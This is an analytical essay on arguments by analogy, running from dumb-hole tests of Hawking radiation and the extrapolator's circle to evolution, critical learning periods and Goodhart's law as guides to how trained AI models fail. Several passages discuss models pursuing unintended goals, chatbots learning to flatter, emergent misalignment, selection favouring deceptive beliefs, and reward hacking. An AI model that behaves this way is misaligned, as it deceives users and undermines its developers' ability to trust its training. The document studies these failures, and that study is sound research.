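In 1975 Stephen Hawking published a calculation showing that black holes should give off a faint glow of heat. Nobody expects to see it, because it would be far colder than the background radiation that fills space. In 1981 William Unruh proposed that physicists look for the same effect in a moving fluid. Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2019), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, give the example of a draining bathtub with a loudspeaker under the plughole. If the water runs down faster than sound can travel up through it, no sound gets out, just as no light gets out of a black hole. Physicists call this a "dumb hole", meaning mute. Sound in such a fluid obeys equations of the same form as those Hawking used. With the speed of sound in place of the speed of light, his calculation predicts that the edge of a dumb hole will emit faint thermal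 noise. In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported detecting the effect in a Bose–Einstein condensate, a gas cooled to almost absolute zero.

To work out whether such a result bears on black holes, Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2019), in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, use a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which an arrow from one statement to another means that the truth of the first directly affects the probability of the second. Theirs has four statements:

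- X: physics at extremely high frequencies makes no significant difference to the radiation.
- M: Hawking's model describes black holes adequately.
- A: the corresponding fluid model describes the laboratory system adequately.
- E: the experiment detects the radiation.

Arrows run from X to M, from X to A, and from A to E.

X is there because Hawking's calculation has a flaw. When the radiation is traced back to the edge of the black hole, its wavelengths become so short that nobody trusts the theory he used. The fluid calculation has a matching flaw, because it involves sound waves much shorter than the distance between molecules, and a fluid isn't continuous at that scale. If the predicted noise still appears in the laboratory, the flaw didn't make the fluid prediction wrong, and perhaps the matching flaw doesn't make Hawking's prediction wrong either.

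Physicists also have a theoretical reason to believe X. In 2005 Unruh and Ralf Schützhold showed that, under certain conditions, a wide range of possible high-frequency effects would leave the radiation almost unchanged in both fluids and black holes. This is a universality argument, which means an argument that some behaviour does not depend on what a system is made of.

Without X, no path connects the laboratory to the black hole, and P(M | E) = P(M). The matching equations make no difference to this. As Dardashti and colleagues point out, someone who knows only that the equations match has no reason to think the match reflects anything deeper, so a detection in the cold gas should leave that person's opinion of black holes where it was. With X in the diagram, the detection raises the probability of M by

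x(1 − x) · (m₁ − m₀) · (α − β) / (xα + (1 − x)β)

Here x is the prior probability of X, m₁ and m₀ are the probabilities of M if X is true and if it is false, and α and β are the probabilities of a detection if X is true and if it is false. The increase is zero if we are already certain about X, or if X makes no difference to black holes or to the experiment. Otherwise, it is positive as long as X makes both M and the detection more likely.

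### More experiments, smaller gains

Physicists can also build dumb holes from water waves, light in optical fibres and other media. Each success makes X more probable, and so makes M more probable too. But however many different systems show the effect, the total increase in the probability of M can never exceed

(1 − x) · (m₁ − m₀)

The experiments provide evidence about black holes only through X, so once X is practically certain, further successes add almost nothing, even though Hawking's model may still be wrong for some other reason. Dardashti and colleagues call this levelling-off saturation. In one of their examples, m₁ − m₀ is 0.8 and each success is 1.9 times as likely if X is true as if it is false. If x is 0.5, the first success raises the probability of M by 0.12 and the first four raise it by 0.34. An unlimited number would raise it by only 0.40.

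They also prove that physicists learn more about black holes from an experiment when they are less sure of their model of the laboratory system, because a success that everyone expected is weak evidence. They therefore suggest that, other things being equal, superfluid helium-3 would be a more informative medium than a Bose–Einstein condensate, which physicists understand better. Nappo and Cangiotti (2022), in *What is so special about analogue simulations?*, reject this advice because physicists who don't understand a medium can't tell whether the noise they have measured is the analogue of Hawking radiation. This objection doesn't refute the theorem, but it describes a case where other things are not equal, and they rarely are. Nappo and Cangiotti recommend using a variety of familiar media instead, much as a drug looks more promising for people if it works in several populations of mice.

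### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

Crowther and colleagues think that no number of dumb holes can confirm anything about black holes. Experiments on fluids can support the claim that anything Hawking's model describes will radiate, but not the claim that actual black holes radiate. The second claim also requires the assumption that the model describes black holes, which is what is in doubt. In their view, this assumption is hidden in the Bayesian version's arrow from X to M, because anyone who draws that arrow has already decided that black holes are probably the same kind of system as those in the laboratory. They find it absurd that physicists could become more and more certain about black holes "without ever looking at a black hole".

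They compare this to a dispute about consciousness. A functionalist gives a probability of 0.75 to the claim that anything organised in the right way is conscious, and a dualist gives it 0.01. If observing conscious humans raised both figures, we could confirm that the population of China, taken as a whole, is conscious just by observing enough humans. This comparison is less damaging than it looks, because dualists expect humans to be conscious just as firmly as functionalists do, so α equals β and the formula gives no increase.

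The objection about the arrow is harder to answer. Evans and Thébault (2019), in *On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge*, reply that if the complaint is merely that M must start with some probability above zero, it applies to all learning from experience, because Bayes' theorem leaves a prior of zero at zero whatever anyone observes. They think the more serious complaint concerns the rule of inference that lets physicists reason from things they can reach to things of another type that they can't. Defending the rule by using it would persuade nobody who doubted it. But physicists can support it in other ways, for instance by finding an effect in one kind of system, predicting it in a second kind and then checking. Evans and Thébault call this support from independent kinds of reasoning "inductive triangulation".

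Their main example is the nuclear reactions that power stars. Practically no light from a star's core escapes directly, and nobody can experiment there. Physicists still had good grounds for their theory of these reactions, because they had studied nuclear processes on earth and the theory fitted the brightness, temperature and chemical make-up of stars. The example shows that we can gain knowledge of a target we cannot reach. It is less helpful for dumb holes, because a star's brightness is an observation of the target itself. Physicists later got more direct evidence from neutrinos, particles that do escape from the core, and Evans and Thébault think the theory was established only then. They agree that dumb holes alone could not establish Hawking's radiation.

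Nappo and Cangiotti take a middle position. They accept that dumb holes confirm Hawking's prediction a little. Galileo's argument for mountains on the moon also assumed something in dispute, that light behaves there as it does on earth, and it would be odd to say that his argument gave its conclusion no support. But they think Dardashti and colleagues overrate the universality argument when they use it to put x above one half. Unruh and Schützhold showed that the radiation survives if certain conditions hold near the edge, but nobody knows whether those conditions hold for black holes. A lower x makes the first experiments count for less. In the example above, if x is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the first success adds about 0.06 to the probability of M, half as much as before.

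These philosophers disagree about whether anyone is entitled to a value above zero for m₁ − m₀, the difference that X makes to black holes, but none of them disputes the algebra. Dumb holes can't settle the disagreement, because they provide evidence about x alone. They can still be worth building. *Analogue Quantum Simulation* (Hangleiter, Carolan and Thébault, 2021) describes guiding later experiments and suggesting theories as the uncontroversial uses of such systems, and Crowther and colleagues also value them for exploring what Hawking's model implies.

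### The extrapolator's circle

In medicine and social policy, researchers can usually learn something about the target, but they risk having to learn so much that they no longer need the analogy. For example, they give a chemical to rats to find out whether it causes cancer in people. The test is useful only if the chemical acts in people roughly as it does in rats, but if the researchers already know how it acts in people, they don't need the rats. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in his book *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

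Khosrowi (2019) gives a schematic version in *Extrapolation of causal effects*. Suppose X causes Y through Z in one population. To be sure the same holds in a second population, one might check there that X causes Z and that Z causes Y. But those two checks already show that X causes Y in the second population, so the study of the first was unnecessary.

In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott objects that the simpler approach of assuming source and target are alike until someone finds a difference makes the inference easiest to justify where researchers know least. Bartha's requirement that there be no known critical disanalogy has the same weakness if people use it to judge probability, a use he did not intend.

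Steel's solution is to compare only part of the process. Researchers first work out the chain of causes in the source, then examine the stages where the target is likely to differ. The best stage to examine is a late one that every effect has to pass through. If a change at the start of the chain still reaches that stage in the target, earlier differences have not blocked it, and researchers don't need to identify them.

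His example is aflatoxin, a poison that some moulds produce. It causes cancer in rats, but researchers had not found that it did so in mice. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which is itself a major cause of liver cancer. Feeding aflatoxin to people to settle the matter would have been unethical, so researchers compared how the three species process it. The first phase was similar in all three, though faster in mice. In the second phase, mice made the poison harmless very effectively, while rats and humans did not. In rat livers, a product of the poison bound to DNA, and the affected cells had unusually many mutations of a particular kind. Researchers found the same mutations in human cells in the laboratory. They could therefore conclude that the rat was a better guide to humans than the mouse without tracing the whole process from poison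 to tumour in a human.

Trott adds that the human cells had substantially more of the bound product than the rat cells did, which suggests that the effect in rats may be a lower limit for the effect in people. But as Trott also notes, the human cells were in a dish and the rat cells were in living animals, so the difference may come from the dish.

Khosrowi argues that the method does much less to predict the effect of an intervention that nobody has yet tried in the target. In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten the poison and developed cancer, and the question was whether one had caused the other. Suppose instead that free bed nets have reduced malaria in one region, and a government wants to know whether they would do so in another. The nets work only if people hang them over their beds, and in some places people have used them for fishing. Where nobody has handed out nets, there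 are no statistics on how people use them. Handing some out would answer the question, but it would also make the first region's results unnecessary. Khosrowi suggests studying parts of the process instead, such as whether the insecticide kills local mosquitoes, and asking people what they would do with a net.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how much it matters whether the target is the right kind of system. Let G be the claim that some general mechanism is real, say that pressure on a score makes the score a worse measure. Someone starts by giving G a probability of 0.5. A study of schools then finds the effect. Call this finding E, and suppose it had a probability of 0.9 if G is true and 0.3 if G is false, since schools might have the problem for reasons of their own. By Bayes' theorem,

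P(G | E) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.75

Now let T be the claim that a particular AI model will show a corresponding failure, and let u be the probability that the model is the kind of system that G covers. Assume that u does not depend on G or E. If G is true and covers the model, T has a probability of 0.8. Otherwise it has a probability of 0.2, because the model might fail for some unrelated reason. Then

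P(T | E) = 0.2 + 0.6 · u · P(G | E)

The table gives the probability of T for three values of u. The "Two studies" column assumes a second, independent study as informative as the first, which raises the probability of G to 0.9.

| u | No studies | One study | Two studies | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

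If the model is certainly the right kind of system, one study of schools raises the probability of failure from 0.50 to 0.65. If there is only a one-in-five chance that it is, the same study raises the probability from 0.26 to 0.29, and further studies of schools cannot raise it above 0.32, which is another case of saturation. In the terms of Dardashti and colleagues, G corresponds to X and T to M, so m₁ − m₀ is 0.6u and the largest possible increase is half of that.

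Suppose that u is 0.2 and one study of schools is already in. Any amount of further research on schools would add at most 0.03 to the probability of T, while a single study of the model that raised u to 0.6 would add 0.18. The formula multiplies u by the probability of G, so a small increase in whichever is lower raises the probability of T the most. Evidence about u is therefore not always more useful, but people tend to argue from sources that have been studied for decades to models that hardly anyone has examined, and in those cases u is lower.

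The ceiling of 0.32 depends on the assumption that research on the source reveals nothing about u. Ten more studies of schools probably wouldn't change u. But if researchers found the same mechanism in schools, hospitals, police forces and simple computer programs, it would be reasonable to think the mechanism covers more kinds of system than previously thought, and u would rise. Evans and Thébault hope for this kind of support from dumb holes in many different media.

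The figure of 0.3 for the probability of E if G is false also assumes that someone chose to study schools before knowing what they would find. People who argue from analogy often look for a source that fits. If they would have found one with probability 0.8 even though G was false, the probability of G rises only to 0.53, and with u at 1 the probability of T rises from 0.50 to 0.52. When the evidence is that two literatures read alike, it matters just as much how likely they would be to read alike if G were false.

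Steel's method offers a way to learn about u before the failure occurs. Before gaming can spread in a school, someone has to discover how to raise scores without teaching the subject, which teachers can work out from old exam papers. Any gaming has to pass through this stage of discovery, and the two cases may well differ here because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model has already produced. Researchers can sample many of the model's attempts before training and look for any that pass the tests by cheating. Their estimate of u should go up if they find some and down if they find none, though not to zero, since the model may produce such attempts later as it changes. If u were 0, the probability of T would be 0.2 regardless of the evidence from schools.

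## What does biology show about how trained models fail?

People who expect AI training to go wrong have compared it to evolution for well over a decade, mostly without experiments. But researchers have used experiments to test another comparison from biology. Animals have critical periods early in life, when poor experience does lasting harm, and the researchers tested whether neural networks have them too.

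### The argument from evolution

Much of the current vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which calls a system an optimizer if it searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on a goal represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in without searching for ways to do so, so it isn't an optimizer, though the person who designed it was. Training is an optimizer because it searches for good weights. The network it produces usually isn't one, but if it is, its goal might differ from the score used in training.

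They illustrate this with evolution. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. Natural selection favoured genes according to how well their carriers passed them on.
2. In humans, it produced brains that make plans and pursue goals.
3. Spreading genes is mostly not among those goals. People want food, friendship and much else, and some decide to have no children.
4. Training likewise favours weights according to a score.
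5. So training may produce a model that makes plans and pursues goals, and those goals may differ from the score.

In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison with evolution "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. They don't expect it to survive close scrutiny, and they offer other arguments for their conclusions. It does succeed as an existence proof, because one example is enough to show that selection by one criterion can produce something that pursues a different goal.

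Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute rely on evolution more heavily in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book's online supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, explains why they expect a mismatch. A squirrel would have to understand winter, hunger and mating to hide nuts for the sake of having descendants. Its ancestors had to survive winters long before their brains could do this, so selection favoured a simple urge to hide nuts. Similarly, it was easier for genes to link sweetness to pleasure than to build in a concept of nutrition, and sweetness was a good enough guide until people could manufacture sweets. Yudkowsky and Soares think that gradient descent also strengthens whatever most easily improves the score, and that a model will therefore pick up drives that suit its developers only under training conditions.

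This gives the argument a prior association, in Bartha's sense, between selection by a score and unintended goals, but it doesn't show how often the mismatch will occur. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* criticises a version that infers that AIs *will not* want to minimise their loss from the fact that humans don't try to maximise their fitness. That conclusion needs far more support than the claim that they *might not*. The essay also objects that evolution has no goals, which is equally true of gradient descent, but it accepts that one can reword the argument to avoid this objection.

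### What selection acts on

Natural selection changes genomes. A genome builds a brain with a reward system, and the brain then learns for decades from experiences that selection has no access to. Gradient descent directly changes the weights of the network that acts.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that this difference undermines the comparison. In the argument from evolution, humans are a system trained in one environment and then moved to another, where their goals stopped matching the criterion of reproductive fitness. Pope replies that a person born today is a new system, trained from birth on different data. The brain learns from its own rewards and prediction errors, neither of which refers to fitness. So it is unsurprising that people don't value fitness, and Pope thinks we can learn nothing from this about a model whose own weights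 are adjusted to fit the developer's score.

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that this is hardly reassuring, because if people's values depend so much on what they learn from, a model's values will depend on the details of its training, which developers keep changing. This worry is reasonable, but it no longer depends on evolution as a premise.

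Evolution also provides less feedback than AI training does. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, the optimist points out that the only feedback in natural selection is which genes spread. Many different drives could produce the same result, so the ones we evolved depended on accidents of our ancestors' surroundings. Developers can train a model on billions of examples of what it should output, which leaves far fewer possibilities for what it learns.

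The pessimist answers with examples of animal breeding that went wrong. When experimenters selected insects for small populations, the insects ate larvae instead of breeding less. When breeders chose the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay fewer eggs. The optimist replies that such results surprise only breeders who haven't thought carefully about what they are selecting for, and that breeding has also produced loyal dogs.

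*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* also argues that training is more like breeding than natural selection. The comparison with natural selection suggests that a model's goals may have little to do with the score, while the comparison with breeding suggests that developers will often get roughly what they select for, but that careless criteria will have nasty side effects. The aggressive hens are more like reward hacking than like people using contraception.

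Recent training methods have made the comparison with evolution a little closer in one respect. More now happens between updates, because a model may write thousands of words of reasoning before it receives a single score. But unlike a newborn, the model starts each problem with what it learned from human text, and the update changes the same weights that produced the reasoning.

### The sharp left turn

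People also use evolution to argue that AI abilities will increase suddenly. Human abilities hardly changed for a long time, then grew enormously in a period that was short by evolutionary standards. On this view, a model's abilities could jump in the same way during training, and the methods that had kept it safe would then fail. Writers on AI call this a "sharp left turn". Someone can accept that training may produce unintended goals and still reject this argument, since goals can go wrong without any jump in ability.

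Pope attributes the jump in human capabilities to culture. If a brain makes two learning updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while evolution takes one step. On this account, other animals lose everything their brains have learned when they die. Once humans could pass on even one ten-thousandth of what they learned, knowledge accumulated about 100,000 times as fast as evolution could change genes. AI developers don't throw away a billion steps of learning after every small adjustment, so they have no comparable amount of lost learning to recover.

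Pope says that for AI to repeat the human jump for the same reasons, a developer would have to deliberately create an inner learner whose training signal doesn't include human values, give it billions of times more optimising power than the process that built it, and let it run unsupervised. Mowshowitz considers these conditions far too strict. He says it doesn't matter whether anyone creates the inner learner deliberately, and that it needs only to be better than the outer process at the relevant tasks, by any margin.

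Pope and Mowshowitz also disagree about what counts as a similar cause. Pope accepts that progress could speed up sharply if AIs contributed to AI research or collected their own training data, but he expects a smaller jump than the one human culture produced. Mowshowitz thinks these two processes closely resemble humans working out how to teach other humans. The AI processes and human teaching are alike in that each generation's output improves the next one's training. Whether the jump would be as large depends on how much learning is currently wasted, which we can't infer from this similarity.

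Mowshowitz has a more general reply, which also applies to the argument about goals. If human abilities had grown steadily over millions of years and people consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness, almost everyone would treat this as reassuring evidence about AI. He argues that what actually happened must therefore be at least slightly worrying.

Probability theory supports this step. If one possible observation would lower the probability of a hypothesis, the alternative must raise it. But this reasoning applies to someone who doesn't yet know why human abilities jumped, while Pope's claim is about someone who knows the cause and knows that AI training lacks it. In the previous section's example, u was the probability that a model is the kind of system a mechanism covers. Pope in effect sets u to zero, and Mowshowitz needs only a value above zero. Zero is hard to defend because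 nobody can be certain about human prehistory or how people will build future AI. Still, the imagined history gives no reason to think that u is large, and if it is small, evolution should change our expectations very little.

### Choosing the source

Another objection is that people choose analogies that support the conclusions they want. Some have compared training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may seem charming for years and then attack its keeper. They could as easily have chosen a golden retriever puppy, which would probably grow up gentle. Both comparisons describe possible outcomes without showing how likely they are.

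The same objection applies to evolution. One could instead compare training to learning within a lifetime. The brain's reward system would correspond to the developer's score, and a person's values to the model's goals. Pope thinks this comparison is much more informative than evolution, though in a footnote he calls that a very low bar. This comparison doesn't point clearly in one direction either, because a child praised for sharing may come to care about other people or about praise.

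A defender of the evolution argument can say, as the pessimist does in *The Standard Analogy*, that evolution is our only example of an optimising process that has produced general intelligence. This is a good reply because it gives a reason for choosing evolution that doesn't depend on the outcome. But nobody can estimate a frequency from a single case. To do that, someone would have to list the relevant processes before looking at their results, including those that produced friendly dogs as well as those that produced aggressive hens, and count how often the product pursued what the process had selected for.

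### Experiments on goals

Hubinger and colleagues also describe a thought experiment that doesn't involve biology. An agent gets a reward for reaching a door in each maze, and every door in training happens to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. If the agent later enters a maze with blue doors and red objects, it might skilfully go to either.

Two years later, the coin-game experiment produced this kind of failure in a real network, when the agent ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is much better evidence about training than anything from evolution, because it comes from a trained network. The experiment also shows that the failure arose because reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level coincided throughout training, which suggests that putting the coin in different places during training could prevent it.

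The experiment supports only part of the evolution argument. It showed what the agent did, but not that the agent was searching through plans using a goal represented inside it, which Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer requires. The agent had also learned only from its game. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want, which might help it learn the intended goal when two goals fit its training equally well.

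Yudkowsky and Soares think the same thing is already happening in chatbots. "Do what is genuinely helpful" and "do what makes people approve" both fit much of the training data, and chatbots have learned to flatter. But in many cases training directly rewarded flattery, so the bad behaviour earned more reward, whereas in the coin game both goals earned the same reward. A badly chosen reward therefore explains much of the flattery better than goal misgeneralisation does.

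More recent experiments on language models show how much depends on what a model already knows. In Betley and colleagues' experiments, training on insecure code caused emergent misalignment only when the user in the examples hadn't asked for insecure code. The code was the same in both cases, and only the apparent reason for writing it differed. This is a different failure from running past the coin, but it matters for the comparison with evolution because natural selection has nothing that corresponds to the apparent reason. A gene spreads or fails to spread regardless of what anybody intended.

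### Selection among models

Natural selection may apply literally to one part of AI development, the competition between models in the market. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, they pass on their traits, and some survive and reproduce more than others because of those traits. *The Selfish Machine* reports the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that AI systems already meet all three, since models differ, new versions descend from old ones, and less successful models disappear from the market. If he is right, researchers can study this selection without asking how closely models resemble living things.

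In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated the evolution of a population of models. Each model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has one number for how good it looks on the developer's test and another for how much good it does. Models with higher test scores are more likely to be parents of the next generation. A belief counts as deceptive if it looks good on the test but does harm.

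In the simplest version, the starting share of deceptive beliefs is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

where ρ is the correlation between the two numbers. If the test has nothing to do with real value, ρ is 0 and a quarter of the beliefs are deceptive to begin with. Selection raised this to about 35%. With ρ at 1 there were none at the start or the end.

In a later version, Eicher drew the beliefs from three clusters, described as benign, neutral and deceptive. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the beliefs, the final share of deceptive beliefs was 32%. The share rose because benign and deceptive beliefs looked equally good on the test, so selection removed mainly the neutral ones. The increase is probably smaller than these figures suggest, since some beliefs from the neutral cluster can also look good and do harm.

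The simulation shows what selection by an imperfect test can do under these assumptions. It contains no actual AI models, so it can't show how well real tests track real value. It also concerns which models developers keep and build on, not what goals a single training run produces.

### A cataract for a neural network

A kitten that has one eye covered early in life can permanently lose the use of that eye, but covering it later has little effect. Children whose cataracts initially go untreated can likewise have poor vision even after surgery. The usual explanation is that biochemical changes make the brain less plastic, meaning less able to form new connections, as it ages.

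In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) tested whether a network with no biochemistry would show the same pattern. They trained it to recognise objects in colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. To imitate a cataract, they shrank every image to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarged it again, which destroyed the fine detail. After a certain number of epochs (passes through the training images), they removed the blur and trained the network for another 160 epochs on clear images, so every network saw the same number of clear images however long the blur had lasted.

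When a network's training images stayed blurred beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, its final accuracy was much worse, with up to three times as many errors as a network that had never seen blurred images. In another experiment, the images were blurred for 40 epochs at different points in training. The damage was greatest when the blur began around epoch 30, while the network was still improving quickly, and later blurring did little or nothing. Kittens deprived of sight in one eye for 10 to 12 days at different ages show a similar pattern.

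Achille and colleagues also tested whether any early disturbance would do the same harm. Turning the images upside down or shuffling the labels left no lasting damage, and adult humans also adapt to seeing the world upside down. Replacing the images with random noise did less harm than blurring them, even though noise contains no information about the objects, because the network learned from blurred images that objects have no fine detail. Animals raised in complete darkness can also be harmed less than animals raised in the light with a visual defect, because darkness can lengthen their critical period.

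The comparison with kittens is looser than the matching curves suggest. The networks had a defect like a cataract, while the kittens had one eye closed. The researchers measured how well the networks classified objects, but in the kittens they measured sharpness of vision or connections in the brain, and they rescaled the curves to compare them. Still, early blur did impair the networks, regardless of how well the curves match.

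To see what was changing inside the network, the researchers used a quantity called Fisher information. If the weights change by a small amount δw, the network's output changes by roughly

δw · F δw

where F is the Fisher information matrix. A large F means that the output depends strongly on the current weights. Its overall size rose quickly early in training and then fell, even as accuracy kept improving, and sensitivity to blur rose and fell with it. After a long period of blur, the network relied more on its upper layers and less on the middle ones, and it didn't reorganise when the images became clear. Achille and colleagues concluded that critical periods may come from learning itself and not only from biochemistry.

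### Finding the mechanism

A network that recognises photographs is too complicated for anyone to work out exactly why early blur harms it. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, looked for the effect in much simpler networks, where each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. This makes the equations of learning simple enough to analyse.

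They gave their network two pathways, A and B, like two eyes, whose outputs are added together. Suppose the correct strength of some feature is S, and the pathways currently contribute K_A and K_B. In a pathway with D layers, the final weight grows at a rate proportional to

q^(D−1) · (S − K_A − K_B)

where q is the size of the pathway's earlier weights. The bracket is what remains to be learned. A pathway that is already strong grows faster, and this advantage increases with depth. Both pathways stop when the bracket reaches zero.

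The equation explains the critical period. If B is blocked at the start, A grows until it supplies the whole feature. B still works once it is unblocked, but it has nothing left to learn. In one simulation, A learned every feature when B was blocked for the first 150 epochs. An equally long block starting at epoch 400 affected only the features that neither pathway had yet learned, and one starting at epoch 750 had almost no effect.

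The model also reproduces a more surprising result from biology. In 1972 R. W. Guillery covered one eye of young animals and damaged a small part of the retina in the other. The covered eye later learned to see only in the region that matched the damage. When Kleinman and colleagues blocked B and permanently removed one feature from A, B later learned only that feature. Competition explains why the covered eye recovered in just that region, which a general loss of plasticity with age would not.

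The blocked pathway had therefore not lost its ability to learn. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) distinguishes such winner-take-all effects from cases where a whole network becomes harder to train. The two-pathway network also ended up with the same overall output whichever pathway dominated, so it is a better model of one eye taking over from the other than of a drop in accuracy.

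For that, Kleinman and colleagues used a different task, in which a network had to fill in a 100 by 100 table of numbers from 2,000 known entries. Training it first on a table with a more complicated pattern made its later guesses worse, especially in deeper networks. A network with one layer showed no effect, but only because it couldn't guess the missing entries anyway. With 3,000 or 4,000 known entries, the harm disappeared. When there were few known entries, many tables fitted them, and the network kept features from its earlier training that were wrong for the new table but still fitted the known entries. The coin-game agent had the same problem, because more than one solution also fitted its training levels.

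### Is the damage permanent?

Achille and colleagues wrote that no amount of further training could undo the damage. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated their experiment on one of the network types they had used and found the same drop in accuracy, then removed most of it by changing a single setting.

The setting was the learning rate, the step size in gradient descent. In both studies it shrank by 3% after every epoch, a common way to help training converge. After 100 epochs it was 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, of its starting value. A network that had spent 100 epochs on blurred images therefore had to learn from the clear ones in very small steps. When Pawlak reset the rate to its original value as the blur ended, the network almost caught up with one trained on clear images throughout. Recovery improved as the new rate increased.

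Achille and colleagues had tried to rule out this explanation by keeping the learning rate constant, and the critical period remained. But their constant rate was 0.001, a fiftieth of the starting rate in their main experiment. Taking small steps throughout training could also prevent recovery, so the control doesn't rule out what Pawlak found.

The result bears on a dispute about why people find it harder to learn a language later in life. *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025) describes two explanations. The brain may lose plasticity on a biological timetable, or learning a language may itself reduce plasticity. Experiments on models can help separate the two because researchers control what data a model receives and when. The deep linear networks support the idea that learning alone can produce a critical period, since their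 learning rate never changed. Pawlak's networks had a timetable, because the experimenter decided in advance that their learning would slow down. Both mechanisms can therefore produce critical periods in networks, but neither result shows which matters more in kittens or children.

### The five questions

The table applies the five questions from the section on soundness to both analogies.

| | Evolution and unintended goals | Early deprivation and early bad data |
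|---|---|---|
| Is the source finding well established? | Yes, but general intelligence evolved only once | Yes, in several species and senses |
| What causes the effect there? | Selection favours simple drives that work at the time; learning during life then shapes them | Falling plasticity and competition between inputs, in disputed proportions |
| Are those causes present in the target? | Partly: training also favours whatever easily raises the score | Competition, yes; a falling learning rate resembles falling plasticity |
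| Is there a critical disanalogy? | Probably, for strong versions: training changes the acting network directly | For permanence, yes: developers can raise the learning rate again |
| Does it predict something a rival account denies? | Little so far | Yes: blur does more harm than noise, and a blocked pathway recovers only what the other lacks |

The evolution argument is weakest on the last question. It predicts that a model may pursue something other than the intended goal, but so does the simpler observation that training data often fit more than one goal. We can also use that observation to tell when to expect this failure, which we can't do with evolution. For the argument to add something, a defender would have to name a failure that we would expect from evolution but not from ambiguous data, and then look for it in trained models.

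The critical-period analogy deserves more confidence, but only for a narrower claim than "early damage is permanent". Pawlak's remedy of resetting the learning rate was less effective when only some kinds of object were blurred early in training. The network later often mistook other objects for the blurred kinds, even though its overall accuracy stayed high.

These experiments also used small networks, mostly trained on images, so applying them to language models requires another analogy. The table-filling results suggest that early bad data should do the most harm where later training has too few good examples to rule out what the model first learned, and little harm where good examples are plentiful. Researchers could test this by starting small language models on the same flawed text, then varying how much good text on the same subject they train on afterward.

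## Is reward hacking the same process as teaching to the test?

We can check the analogy with teaching to the test more closely than the one from evolution. The school in the first section was imaginary, but researchers have spent decades measuring what happens in real ones. Economists have also modeled the idea behind teaching to the test mathematically, and two researchers recently applied that model to AI training.

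### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

In the early 1970s central banks began trying to control inflation by setting targets for the amount of money in the economy. Each bank tended to choose whichever measure of money had been the most reliable guide to national income. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down, often most severely for the measures that banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something.

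Goodhart later described this as a "humorous, throwaway line" with no deeper analysis behind it, in an account that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came from other writers in the 1990s. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish several failures that people now group under the name.

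The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a related law in the mid-1970s. He wrote that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The second half goes further than Goodhart's law, because a statistical relationship can break down without making anyone's work worse. Campbell's evidence was mostly anecdotal. In Texarkana, private firms taught children who had fallen behind, for fees that depended on the children's test gains. The firms taught them the answers to questions on the final test. Soviet nail factories made only their largest nails when officials judged output by weight, and their smallest when officials judged it by the number of nails.

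Neither law specifies how much pressure it takes to spoil a measure, or how much useful information remains in it afterwards.

### How much do test scores inflate?

If pupils have learned more mathematics, they should do better on any reasonable mathematics test, including one nobody has prepared them for. *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) applied this idea in a large, poor American school district that published every school's results. The district had used one commercial multiple-choice test, Test C, until 1986 and a similar one, Test B, from 1987. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 third-grade pupils in 36 schools.

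The table shows the median school's mathematics score in grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 is the national midpoint for the spring of third grade, and each 0.1 is about a month of schooling.

| Year | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Test C, in its last year of official use | 4.25 |
| 1987 | Test B, in its first year | 3.7 |
| 1990 | Test B, in its fourth year | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Test C, given by the researchers | 3.8 |

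Scores dropped when the district changed tests and recovered as schools got used to the new test, but by then pupils were doing worse on the old one. After an adjustment for the age of Test C's national norms, the median school was about six months behind its official score. Among roughly 750 pupils who took both tests, the median pupil was at the 67th percentile in mathematics on Test B and the 51st on Test C.

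Lack of effort on a test that didn't count can't explain the gap. The researchers checked this by giving another group an unofficial parallel form of Test B, with different questions of the same kind. That group's scores were within two percentile points of the official ones.

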